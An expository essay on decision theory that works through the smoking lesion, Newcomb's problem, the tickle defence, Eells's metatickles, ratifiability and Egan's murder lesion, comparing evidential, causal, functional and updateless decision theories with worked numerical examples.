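# Common causes that act through an agent's own reasoning: decision theory when a gene or lesion shapes how one decides

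## The smoking lesion and the places where a hidden cause can act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility: for each act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. An act can be correlated with an outcome it does nothing to bring about, because an earlier factor, called a common cause, produces both. Since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem, philosophers have disputed whether an agent should treat her own act as evidence about a common cause and choose accordingly.

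The smoking lesion is the standard medical example. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit it to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In the example, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes lung cancer and also, by a separate route, causes people to smoke. Smokers therefore die of cancer far more often than non-smokers do. The agent knows all this but can't test for the lesion. She would enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer.

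### The calculation

Let the lesion cost the agent 100 units of utility, and let smoking add 10 whether or not she has it.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | −100 | 0 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has her use the probability of each state given that she performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) has her use the probability that the state has anyway, where the states describe things her act cannot influence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the two formulas side by side, the first from Richard Jeffrey and the second from David Lewis. In slightly simplified notation:

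EDT: EU(act) = Σ P(state | act) × U(act and state)

CDT: EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act and state)

Under CDT, smoking is worth 10 − 100p and refraining is worth −100p, where p is the probability that the agent has the lesion. Smoking is better by 10 whatever p is, so a CDT agent smokes.

For EDT the probability of the lesion differs between the rows. Smoking is worth 10 − 100 × P(lesion | smoke), and refraining is worth −100 × P(lesion | refrain). Refraining comes out ahead whenever

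P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | refrain) > 0.1.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of carriers smoke, against 20% of everyone else. Then a smoker has the lesion with probability 0.8 and a non-smoker with probability 0.2. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −70 and refraining −20, so an EDT agent refrains. Under CDT, with p at 0.5 for both acts, smoking has a value of −40 and refraining −50, so a CDT agent smokes. If the correlation were much weaker, with a probability of 0.54 for smokers and 0.46 for non-smokers, EDT would favour smoking too (−44 against −46).

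Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the contrast in terms of medical statistics, where the lesion is an ordinary confounder. EDT compares people who actually smoke with people who don't, whereas CDT compares what would happen if an outside intervention made everybody smoke with what would happen if it made everybody stop.

### Newcomb's problem and two newer theories

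In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 99% of the time studies an agent, fills two boxes, and leaves before the agent chooses. A transparent box always holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing.

EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing at $11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or not, and that two-boxing brings her $1,000 more in either case, so she takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion just by renaming its parts, so that a disposition to two-box becomes the lesion and the empty box becomes death. Neither EDT nor CDT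 distinguishes the two problems. Many people want to one-box and also to smoke, but neither theory recommends both.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to justify both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that her way of deciding computes from her beliefs and goals. She looks for the best output, and when she imagines a different one, she also changes everything else that depends on the function. An accurate predictor is related to the agent roughly as two working calculators adding 6288 and 1048 are related to each other. They must agree, though neither affects the other. The imagined prediction therefore changes with the imagined choice, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as under EDT, and the agent one-boxes.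 Cancer doesn't depend on the function, so its probability stays the same whichever choice she imagines, and she smokes.

Yudkowsky supports this split with a thought experiment about contracts. Well in advance, a CDT agent is offered one contract that binds her to one-box and another that binds her never to smoke. She signs the first because it changes what the predictor will find, and turns down the second because it won't improve her health. This is a good reason to think the two problems differ. But FDT requires knowing what depends on the agent's function, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working that out, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The dependencies seem obvious for a predictor and an ordinary tumour, but much less so if the lesion helps to determine which function the agent computes.

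In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a policy, meaning an assignment of an act to every observation she might make. She chooses the policy that looks best before she has observed anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theory is called updateless because she settles the policy before she updates on what she sees. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that the best policy in Newcomb's problem from that earlier standpoint is to one-box, so here UDT agrees with EDT. The two theories disagree if both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because she already knows what the predictor did. A good predictor would expect this and leave the million out. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the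 updateless agent notices that she would have liked to commit to one-boxing in that situation, and acts as if she had.

According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT generalises Dai's UDT and succeeds Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. The updateless idea alone does not specify how to work out what would happen under a policy. One version, updateless EDT, conditions on the policy just as EDT conditions on an act; another could hold fixed whatever the policy does not cause, as CDT would. In the smoking case as described so far, the agent observes nothing that bears on the lesion, so she has no relevant observation to disregard, and her choice will depend on which version she uses.

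### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT deny that it forbids smoking. Their argument uses the idea of screening off. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but it gives no further evidence to someone who already knows the air pressure. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, S is a sign of a cause C, and C produces an effect E. Knowledge of C screens off S from E when P(E | C and S) = P(E | C).

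Ellery Eells applied this to choice in the early 1980s. How does the lesion get people to smoke? Presumably by giving them a desire to smoke, and the agent can tell whether she has that desire. The desire, or "tickle", is what carries the news about the lesion, and she has the news before she acts. Khan gives the argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion affects smoking only through T, then

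P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion),

and it follows that P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and refrain). Once she knows T, the act tells her nothing further.

We can see the effect on EDT with the earlier numbers. Suppose that 80% of carriers and 20% of other people feel an urge to smoke, and that people nearly always follow their urges, with exceptions unrelated to the lesion. An agent who notices the urge now gives herself an 80% chance of having the lesion, whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −70 and refraining −80. An agent who notices no urge puts the chance at 20%, and if smoking would still be worth 10 to her, the values are −10 and −20. In both cases EDT now recommends smoking, as CDT does.

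The defence requires that the lesion work through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she know what those are. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, questions both assumptions and finds the second more doubtful.

### Where the lesion acts

The original story does not settle whether either condition holds. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, the lesion makes people love smoking. In Sjölander's, it makes them "more prone to smoking", which fits almost any mechanism. A causal diagram of the problem has one arrow from the lesion to the act, and in the equation for that arrow Sjölander deliberately leaves open how the lesion leads to smoking. A CDT agent can leave this open too, because her calculation needs only the probability of the lesion. But EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, so its advice can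 change with what she can learn about herself before she acts, and that depends on where in her decision the lesion acts.

The lesion could act in at least five places: a felt urge, the utility function (the measure of how much the agent values each outcome), the weighing of reasons, the decision rule that turns beliefs and desires into a choice, and the output after the decision is made. Sjölander's fuller model can represent some of these, since it has separate variables for the agent's picture of the world and the decision theory she follows. The question is what each decision theory advises for each place the lesion could act.

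A felt urge is the easiest of these for the agent to know about, and it is the case the tickle defence fits.

The lesion may instead act after the agent has deliberated. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. The agent may know her beliefs, desires and decision perfectly well, but she cannot yet know whether her body will carry the decision out. Ahmed replies that her real option is then to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene even if succeeding is. That seems right, and it also seems to deal with a case of Yudkowsky and Soares's in which an agent must take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. They argue that an EDT agent who is almost certain she will take the $1 will regard taking the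 $100 as a sign of the ray, and so will leave it. But if the ray strikes only after she has decided, deciding to take the $100 is no sign of it.

The lesion could also change the agent's utility function itself, which can happen without producing anything she can feel. Yudkowsky and Soares model the smoking lesion this way. People with the lesion have one utility function, people without it have another that values smoking at −$1, and the agent cannot tell which is hers. Eells had objected that such ignorance of one's own desires is contrived, and they agree with him. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* disagrees, arguing that an agent can reliably do what maximises her expected utility without knowing what her utilities are, and that many psychological theories hold that people act on desires they don't know they have. It offers a variant in which the gene produces a desire so strong that carriers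 would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. The agent is not a carrier but does not know this.

Whether a lesion could act on the decision rule is more disputed, since Ahmed and Eells both deny it. Ahmed argues that a lesion which makes people smoke would also do so among people who have never heard that smoking and cancer are correlated. Those people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so the lesion could not make them smoke by changing which rule they use. Eells argues that a rational agent will believe that her training and general make-up determine which rule she uses, and that the common cause has no noticeable effect on it.

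Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, answers with a story. Everyone once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it, though at the time there was no correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted far more to avoid cancer; some smoked and some did not. Later research found that the correlation had become real, a randomised trial showed that smoking was not the cause, and interviews found no difference between smokers' and abstainers' beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is a lesion that affects which rule people follow. Neal admits that this is implausible, though not much more so than the usual story. Ahmed's argument does not apply to this case, because it assumes that some people are unaware of the correlation. Neal also replies that Eells's argument works only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and decades of dispute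 over Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people often make them. That reply seems right, since at least one side of the dispute must be wrong.

<!-- Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "That reply is hard to resist, since at least one side of the dispute must be wrong." -->

An agent who has studied decision theory may know which theory she accepts. But Neal stresses that people on both sides think their own rule is the rational one, so neither rule need feel wrong to someone who follows it. Someone who follows a rule without being able to name it may learn which one it is only when she decides.

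The agent's weighing of reasons comes between her desires and her rule. Two people can have the same beliefs and desires and both try to maximise expected utility, yet one may give a vivid pleasure too much weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected to Eells along these lines, arguing that an agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that leads from them to the choice. If a lesion acted on that mechanism, she could know all her beliefs and desires and still miss the lesion's influence, unless she noticed it in the way her deliberation was leaning. Eells later developed a dynamic version of his defence to meet this objection.

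## A lesion that changes how reasons are weighed

A lesion that biases how an agent weighs reasons makes her more likely to smoke without changing what she believes or wants. This is a problem for Eells's defence of EDT.

### Eells's two premises

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells sided with the two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Other two-boxers wanted to give up EDT, but Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, already recommends taking both boxes and agrees with CDT in general.

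His two premises are the two conditions of the tickle defence, but he words the first more strictly, in a passage that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes. The common cause gives a rational person beliefs and desires which, when she evaluates her options rationally, make the act come out best. Eells also assumes that the agent believes this about herself. Let R be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle. Bayes' theorem gives

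P(lesion | smoke and R) = P(lesion | R) × P(smoke | lesion and R) / P(smoke | R).

By the first premise, the lesion influences smoking only through R, so the last two probabilities are equal and cancel, leaving P(lesion | R). The same holds for refraining. The second premise, that she knows R, is needed because otherwise smoking could be evidence about R, and so about the lesion.

Eells also holds that an act is rational only relative to the agent's beliefs and desires, so decision theory applies to ignorant agents as much as to experts. This is in tension with the second premise, because his agent can't be ignorant about herself, however little she knows about the world.

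### Without the first premise

Now suppose the lesion changes the chance of smoking among people with the same R. Among 100 such people, 50 carry the lesion and smoke with probability 0.8, and the other 50 smoke with probability 0.4.

| | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No lesion | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Of the 60 smokers, 40 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke and R) is 0.67. Of the 40 who refrain, 10 have it, so P(lesion | refrain and R) is 0.25. If the lesion lowers utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 10, as before, smoking has an EDT value of −56.7 and refraining −25. Under EDT, the agent should therefore refrain, although she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly. CDT uses a lesion probability of 0.5 for both acts, so smoking has a value of −40 and refraining −50, and she should smoke.

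Refraining would still rank barely above smoking if the lesion raised the chance of smoking only from 40% to 50%. The two probabilities would then be 0.556 and 0.455, a difference of just over 0.1.

Under FDT she should smoke, at least if the dependencies are drawn in the most natural way. The lesion helps determine how she decides, but whether she has it doesn't depend on her decision function's output. She therefore keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.5 whichever output she considers, and gets the same figures as under CDT. Everyone here has the same R, so a policy in UDT is just a choice between smoking and refraining. An agent using updateless EDT treats smoking as evidence of the lesion and refrains, while one using a causal version of UDT would smoke.

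### If she also knows how she weighs

Eells can reply that a rational agent knows more about herself than R. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists the premises of this defence as it stood by the late 1980s. The agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and she knows this. She is also aware of all three, perhaps from observing her own deliberation.

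Suppose there are two ways of weighing R. Vivid weighers give the pleasure extra weight and nearly always smoke, while steady weighers nearly always refrain. If 80% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers are vivid weighers, we get roughly the table above. An agent who knows she is a vivid weigher gives herself a 0.67 chance of having the lesion, whether or not she then smokes. For her, smoking is worth −56.7 and refraining −66.7. A steady weigher who knows her type puts the chance at 0.25, so for her smoking is worth −15 and refraining −25. Smoking is worth more in both cases, so EDT recommends it to both agents.

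So the extra knowledge restores the defence, but oddly, EDT now recommends smoking to the steady weigher, who belongs to a group that nearly always refrains. If people like her smoked, the correlation between the lesion and smoking would vanish among those who know how they weigh and follow EDT. Eells could welcome that, since his claim was about rational agents, and a lesion that distorts someone's weighing makes her less than rational. But someone with the lesion may be unable to detect the distortion, because she can feel a craving before she chooses, whereas the extra weight on pleasure may show up only in the choice.

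In the abstract of a 1984 paper, which PhilArchive reproduces, Eells distinguishes three kinds of metatickle defence and finds weaknesses in each, though one seems to him stronger than the other two. He denies that these weaknesses give CDT an advantage.

### Learning from one's own deliberation

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, develops the idea that an agent learns about herself by deliberating. As Sobel (1986) summarizes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the agent calculates the EDT value of each act and begins to lean towards one. Her leaning gives her new evidence about herself, so she recalculates, adjusts the leaning, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells claims that by then her acts no longer give her evidence about anything she thinks they don't cause.

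In 1982, Skyrms had already built a model in which deliberation fails to produce this agreement. Huttegger sets it out for Newcomb's problem, and it carries over to smoking. In the model, the probability q that the agent currently gives to smoking rises while smoking has the higher EDT value and falls while refraining does. Skyrms also assumes that the gap between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | refrain) shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The rationale is that someone who is nearly sure what she will do has already learned nearly everything she could learn from doing it.

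Suppose the gap is 1.6 × q × (1 − q), which makes it 0.4 when she is evenly torn. Smoking has the higher value only when the gap is under 0.1, which requires q to be below about 0.07 or above about 0.93. She starts at 0.5, where refraining looks better, so q falls to about 0.07. If it fell further, smoking would look better and q would rise again. She therefore stays there, fairly sure that she will refrain but unable to settle on it, and her act is still evidence of the lesion. Only an agent who starts above about 0.93 becomes sure that she will smoke. Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem, who is almost sure she will one-box, as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

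Eells replied by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which makes her avoid indecision late in her deliberation. Huttegger objects that EDT works on beliefs and desires, and this urgency is neither. Eells has therefore in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing. The smoking example supports his doubt, since an agent at q = 0.07 who suddenly felt this urgency would presumably just refrain from smoking.

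His own repair is more convincing. He keeps Skyrms's first assumption but changes the second. The gap now closes because the agent is learning about her attitudes, and she keeps learning even when the two acts are tied. In the smoking case, q falls at first because the gap starts at 0.4. But the gap keeps closing, and once it is under 0.1, smoking looks better and q rises towards 1, even if the gap never disappears.

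The gap must close far enough, though, and Huttegger denies that it always will. Deliberation can cycle without producing any information, and a predictor may know more about how the agent decides than she can learn by reflection. He sees nothing obviously irrational in believing that one is in this position. Our smoker could be in it after reading a medical study. Suppose the study shows that, among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, carriers smoke twice as often as non-carriers, and she can't tell which group she is in, however long she reflects. The gap then stays at about 0.4, and under EDT she should refrain.

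Sobel objects instead that deliberation can lead EDT and CDT to agree on the wrong act. A man at the cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice. He is suggestible, and he is nearly sure that he will go for popcorn if and only if this signal influences him. Going would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As he becomes sure that he will go, he also becomes sure that there is popcorn. Going then gives him no further evidence of popcorn, and it still looks best. But he has learned only about his own deliberation, and he began with good reason to think that the trip would be wasted. CDT, applied to his original beliefs, recommends staying in his seat.

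This problem does not arise in the smoking lesion case. Smoking is better by 10 with or without the lesion, so EDT must favour it once the gap has closed. In the popcorn case, no act is better regardless of the facts, and self-knowledge is not enough to make EDT agree with CDT.

### Agents who are only partly rational

David Lewis raised a more basic objection in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes. He grants that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also be able to advise someone who is only partly rational. Such a person may face the problem because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she can't quite tell how strong her beliefs and desires are. Eells had some sympathy with this demand. He wrote in 1985, in a line that Sobel quotes, that it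 is desirable for a decision theory "to be applicable to less sophisticated agents".

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter joined the critics in 1983 with *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong*. A 1985 reprint added a postscript on Eells's version of the defence, and Eells replied in the same volume.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too, since it requires the agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He argues that to judge which theory is the better guide, we should compare what each recommends to an agent who can follow it. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that self-knowledge need not be conscious. If people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs.

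This answer is fair for the agent who can't tell how strong her desires are. She has failed to supply EDT with its inputs, which is hardly a fault in the theory. The answer is much weaker for the woman who has read the study. She knows her beliefs and desires, has good evidence about the lesion, and calculates correctly. EDT still implies that she should give up a harmless pleasure because of something she knows about herself. Given the same knowledge, CDT implies that she should smoke.

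According to Huttegger, an agent acts with integrity when her choice rests purely on her credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as the correct standard. Someone who thinks that a lesion tilts her weighing of reasons can't see herself as acting this way. To some extent she looks at her own choice as an observer would, and treats it as a symptom of the lesion. Huttegger compares his view with Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice is never evidence, for her, about the past. He claims this only for cases where she acts with integrity.

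He also observes that a CDT agent who believes in such hidden influences is no better off in this respect and may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. This is true but doesn't help EDT much, because the dispute was about which theory recommends the correct choice.

### When deliberation settles only part of the matter

Perhaps decision theory shouldn't advise someone whose act isn't fully up to her. Eells and Elliott Sober defended a view of this kind in 1986. They were concerned with slips, where an agent chooses one act and performs another. Armendt illustrates the difficulty with van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two similar prisoners each decide whether to betray the other, and each believes that if he slips, the other will probably slip in the same direction. Neither can screen off this correlation by studying his own beliefs, desires and deliberation, because these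 don't cause the slips.

Armendt works out what the defence would then need, and calls it symmetric fallibility. For the smoking lesion, the condition is

P(smoke and choose to refrain and R and lesion) = P(refrain and choose to smoke and R and lesion),

and the same without the lesion. Slips into smoking must be exactly as common as slips out of it. Carriers with R then smoke just as often as they choose to smoke, and so do non-carriers. If choosing to smoke is no evidence of the lesion, smoking is no evidence of it either.

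It is unclear why a rational agent should believe that her slips are so neatly balanced. Eells and Sober argue that if she thought her act would match the outcome however she deliberated, she should not regard her problem as one for rational decision. In less extreme cases, they say, CDT does better than EDT only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be applying standards of rational decision.

Armendt is not persuaded. He thinks decision theory applies as long as the act is not inevitable, and slips can be lopsided without making it inevitable. Even if decision theory's relevance came in degrees, EDT would still give bad advice in cases where that relevance was considerable.

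The lesion that distorts weighing supports Armendt's side. A fifth of the carriers in the table refrain, and two fifths of the other people smoke, so the lesion is far from making deliberation pointless. Hunger and tiredness presumably bias how people weigh reasons too, and nobody concludes that hungry people have no use for advice about what to do. Ahmed answers the problem of slips by saying that the agent's real option is only to try to smoke. That doesn't help here, because this lesion acts before she has finished deciding, so trying to smoke is as much a sign of it as smoking is.

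### How sure she has to be

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reconstructs an argument of Ahmed's that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. By refraining, she then learns only that bad news of this sort influences her, which may suggest that she is inclined to follow EDT but is not evidence about her genes. So smoking is not worse news than refraining, which contradicts the supposition. Ahmed concludes that EDT does not recommend refraining.

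An intermediate step in this argument fails if the lesion affects how agents weigh reasons. If carriers give pleasure too much weight, non-carriers are more likely to refrain because smoking is bad news. An agent who refrains for that reason therefore learns something about whether she has the lesion, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

Ahmed also suggests that an agent who is unaware of her desire to smoke will discover it as she deliberates, because in deciding to smoke she becomes confident that she will. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* objects that this comes either too late or too early. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and refraining no longer has a defined EDT value because its probability is zero. While she is only somewhat confident, smoking is still bad news.

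Confidence about how one weighs reasons raises the same difficulty. To put numbers on it, we can assume that the vivid and steady weighers from earlier each do the unexpected thing 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the lesion. The agent has noticed signs that she is a vivid weigher, and these signs give her no other information about the lesion.

| Her confidence that she is a vivid weigher | Chance of the lesion if she smokes | Chance of the lesion if she refrains | EDT's advice |
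|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.28 | Refrain |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.46 | Refrain |
| 99.9% | 0.67 | 0.63 | Smoke |

If she is 99% sure that she is a vivid weigher, refraining would leave two equally likely explanations: she is a vivid weigher who did the unexpected thing, or she is a steady weigher. The second would be good news, and that chance of it is enough for EDT to recommend refraining. EDT recommends smoking only if she is about 99.7% sure of how she weighs, and the rarer the exceptions are, the surer she has to be. A strong craving might make her that certain of her desires, but she would need to be as certain of the rule by which she turns those desires into a choice, and she may have little evidence about that rule until she has chosen.

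## The murder lesion, which causes both the choice and its failure

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is better by 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion, so a CDT agent can ignore what her choice reveals about whether she has it. That evidence matters to her if the lesion also affects whether her act will succeed. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) describes such a case and considers it fatal to CDT.

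Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him and very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. If she doesn't shoot, her life will go on tolerably. She has practised at the range, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and tends to spoil their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

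*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a forum post about a similar example, explains that the gene still causes the act, as in the usual structure, but makes the act lead to the bad outcome instead of causing that outcome separately.

### Two values for the same shot

Let a hit be worth 10, a miss −30, and refraining 0. (Egan himself sets a miss at −10, but most of the later discussion uses −30.) Mary hits with probability 0.95 if she doesn't have the lesion and 0.05 if she does. Shooting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 without the lesion and 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 30 = −28 with it. If p is the probability that she has the lesion,

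EU(shoot) = 8 × (1 − p) − 28 × p = 8 − 36p.

Shooting and refraining are level when p is 8/36, or about 0.22.

Suppose that 1,000 people have faced Mary's choice, as follows.

| | Shoot | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No lesion | 10 | 940 | 950 |

Before Mary decides, her probability of having the lesion is 0.05. With that probability, shooting is worth 6.2, so CDT seems to recommend it. But 40 of the 50 people who shot had the lesion, so given that she shoots, her probability of having it is 0.8. Shooting is then worth −20.8, so EDT recommends refraining.

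Egan thinks EDT gives the right answer here, though he was a causal decision theorist and still rejects EDT because of the smoking lesion. He argues that choosing an option is irrational when you confidently expect it to cause a worse outcome than the alternative. In his supporting example, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. You should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning your neighbours' dogs would be foolish, however good you are at it. But a CDT agent who relies on her general confidence that poisoning would work may well try it.

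Egan's second case is the psychopath button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan reports that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but almost everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press. Egan has no replacement for CDT and says he wishes he did.

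Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does. But Mary's choice to shoot seems harder to defend than two-boxing. Two-boxing is better than one-boxing whatever the predictor did, whereas shooting is much worse than refraining if Mary has the lesion.

### Ratifiability

Mary could take into account what her decision would show. Richard Jeffrey, who had given EDT its standard form, introduced a test for this in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He distinguished finally deciding on an act from performing it, since an agent may decide to do one thing and end up doing another. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility, supposing the agent has finally decided on that act.

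Jeffrey wanted the test to correct EDT's advice in cases like the smoking lesion. In the example where 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, an agent who supposes she has decided to refrain puts her chance of having it at 0.2. Whether she then carries out the decision gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so smoking would still be better by 10, and refraining is therefore unratifiable. If she supposes she has decided to smoke, the chance is 0.8 and smoking is again better by 10, so smoking is ratifiable.

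Brian Skyrms argued, in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, that on a reasonable reading Jeffrey's test makes EDT agree with a suitably informed CDT. Once the agent has taken her final decision into account, the act itself is no further evidence about the lesion. She therefore picks the act that CDT would favour if she already knew what she was going to choose. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, states the condition directly in terms of CDT. If δA is the decision to do A, then A is ratifiable when

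U(A | δA) ≥ U(B | δA) for every alternative B.

Here U is causal expected utility, and the agent conditions only the state probabilities on her decision. If Mary's decision is as good a sign of the lesion as her act would be, the figures are as follows.

| What Mary supposes | Chance of the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision yet | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0 |
| She has decided to shoot | 0.80 | −20.8 | 0 |
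| She has decided to refrain | 0.01 | 7.6 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable. If she decides to shoot, she should expect to miss, so refraining looks better. If she decides to refrain, she should conclude that her aim is probably good, so shooting looks better.

Shooting would be ratifiable if no more than 22% of the people who shot had the lesion, and refraining would be ratifiable if at least 22% of those who refrained had it. If the lesion were common enough in the whole population, CDT would recommend refraining from the start.

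Philosophers had discussed cases of this form long before Egan. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* uses the best-known one, Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities and knows that Death has probably predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Skyrms's "mean demon" of 1982 is another.

One could require agents to choose only ratifiable acts, but Mary would then have no permissible option. Even when one act is ratifiable, following the requirement can lead to a bad choice. In an example by Anil Gupta that Joyce discusses, an agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette, or not smoke. People inclined towards cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would do far worse if they didn't smoke. People inclined not to smoke are best off not smoking. Not smoking is the only ratifiable act, yet it would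 be a terrible choice for someone with a strong urge to smoke.

### Deliberating before applying CDT

Joyce denies that CDT recommends that Mary shoot. He compares her with a blackjack player who has not looked at her second card. From the card she can see, the player can calculate that she should ask for another. But she loses nothing by looking at the hidden card, and it would be silly to act on the calculation without looking. For Joyce, CDT always evaluates acts by the agent's current probabilities, but the agent should act on the result only once those probabilities include all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause.

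Mary's own inclination is part of that evidence. At first she thinks shooting is the better option but that she is unlikely to shoot. Joyce argues that she can't settle on these beliefs if she sees herself as free to do what she thinks best. She should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore more confident that she has the lesion. This lowers the value of shooting, so she has to calculate again.

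He uses Skyrms's model of deliberation with CDT values instead of the EDT values that produced the "nagging Eellsian doubts" about one-boxing. One of his sample updating rules multiplies each act's probability by its utility, then divides by the probability-weighted average utility of all the acts. The rule uses a utility scale on which the worst outcome is zero. Mary starts with a 5% chance of shooting. If the chance of the lesion stays at 80% given that she shoots and 1% given that she refrains, one step raises her chance of shooting to about 6% and her chance of having the lesion to 5.8%. Shooting is now worth 5.9. The process continues until her chance of having the lesion is 22% and her chance of shooting is about 27%. Both acts are then worth 0, so she has no reason to lean further either way.

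Joyce holds that at this equilibrium Mary may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin with any bias she likes: "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" Tossing a coin that leads her to shoot 27% of the time is ratifiable, as long as deciding to toss it gives no evidence about whether she has the lesion. But he sees no reason to prefer it, since it has the same expected utility as every other option.

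Other causal decision theorists give mixed decisions a larger role. Frank Arntzenius and Wallace defend a form of CDT in which deliberation ends in a mixed decision. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that their proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and he tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.

Joyce agrees that Mary will regret whatever she does, but says this doesn't make either act irrational. If she shoots, she will come to think that she probably has the lesion and wish she hadn't shot. When she chooses, though, she thinks there is only a 22% chance that she has it. If she does, shooting leaves her 28 units of utility worse off than refraining. If she doesn't, which has a 78% chance, refraining leaves her 8 units worse off than shooting. These expected losses are equal, so the unconditional utilities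 already include her possible regrets. If she also treated the regrets as a separate objection to shooting, she would be counting them twice.

### Whether Joyce answers Egan

Egan's argument assumes that CDT has Mary act on the beliefs she starts with. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't know of anyone who has defended that theory, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". Joyce is more generous to Egan, conceding that causal decision theorists, including Lewis, have often written as if only the initial probabilities mattered. They had little reason to be careful about this in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing comes out ahead at any probability. Joyce's version is a natural development of CDT, and Egan needs an objection to it as well.

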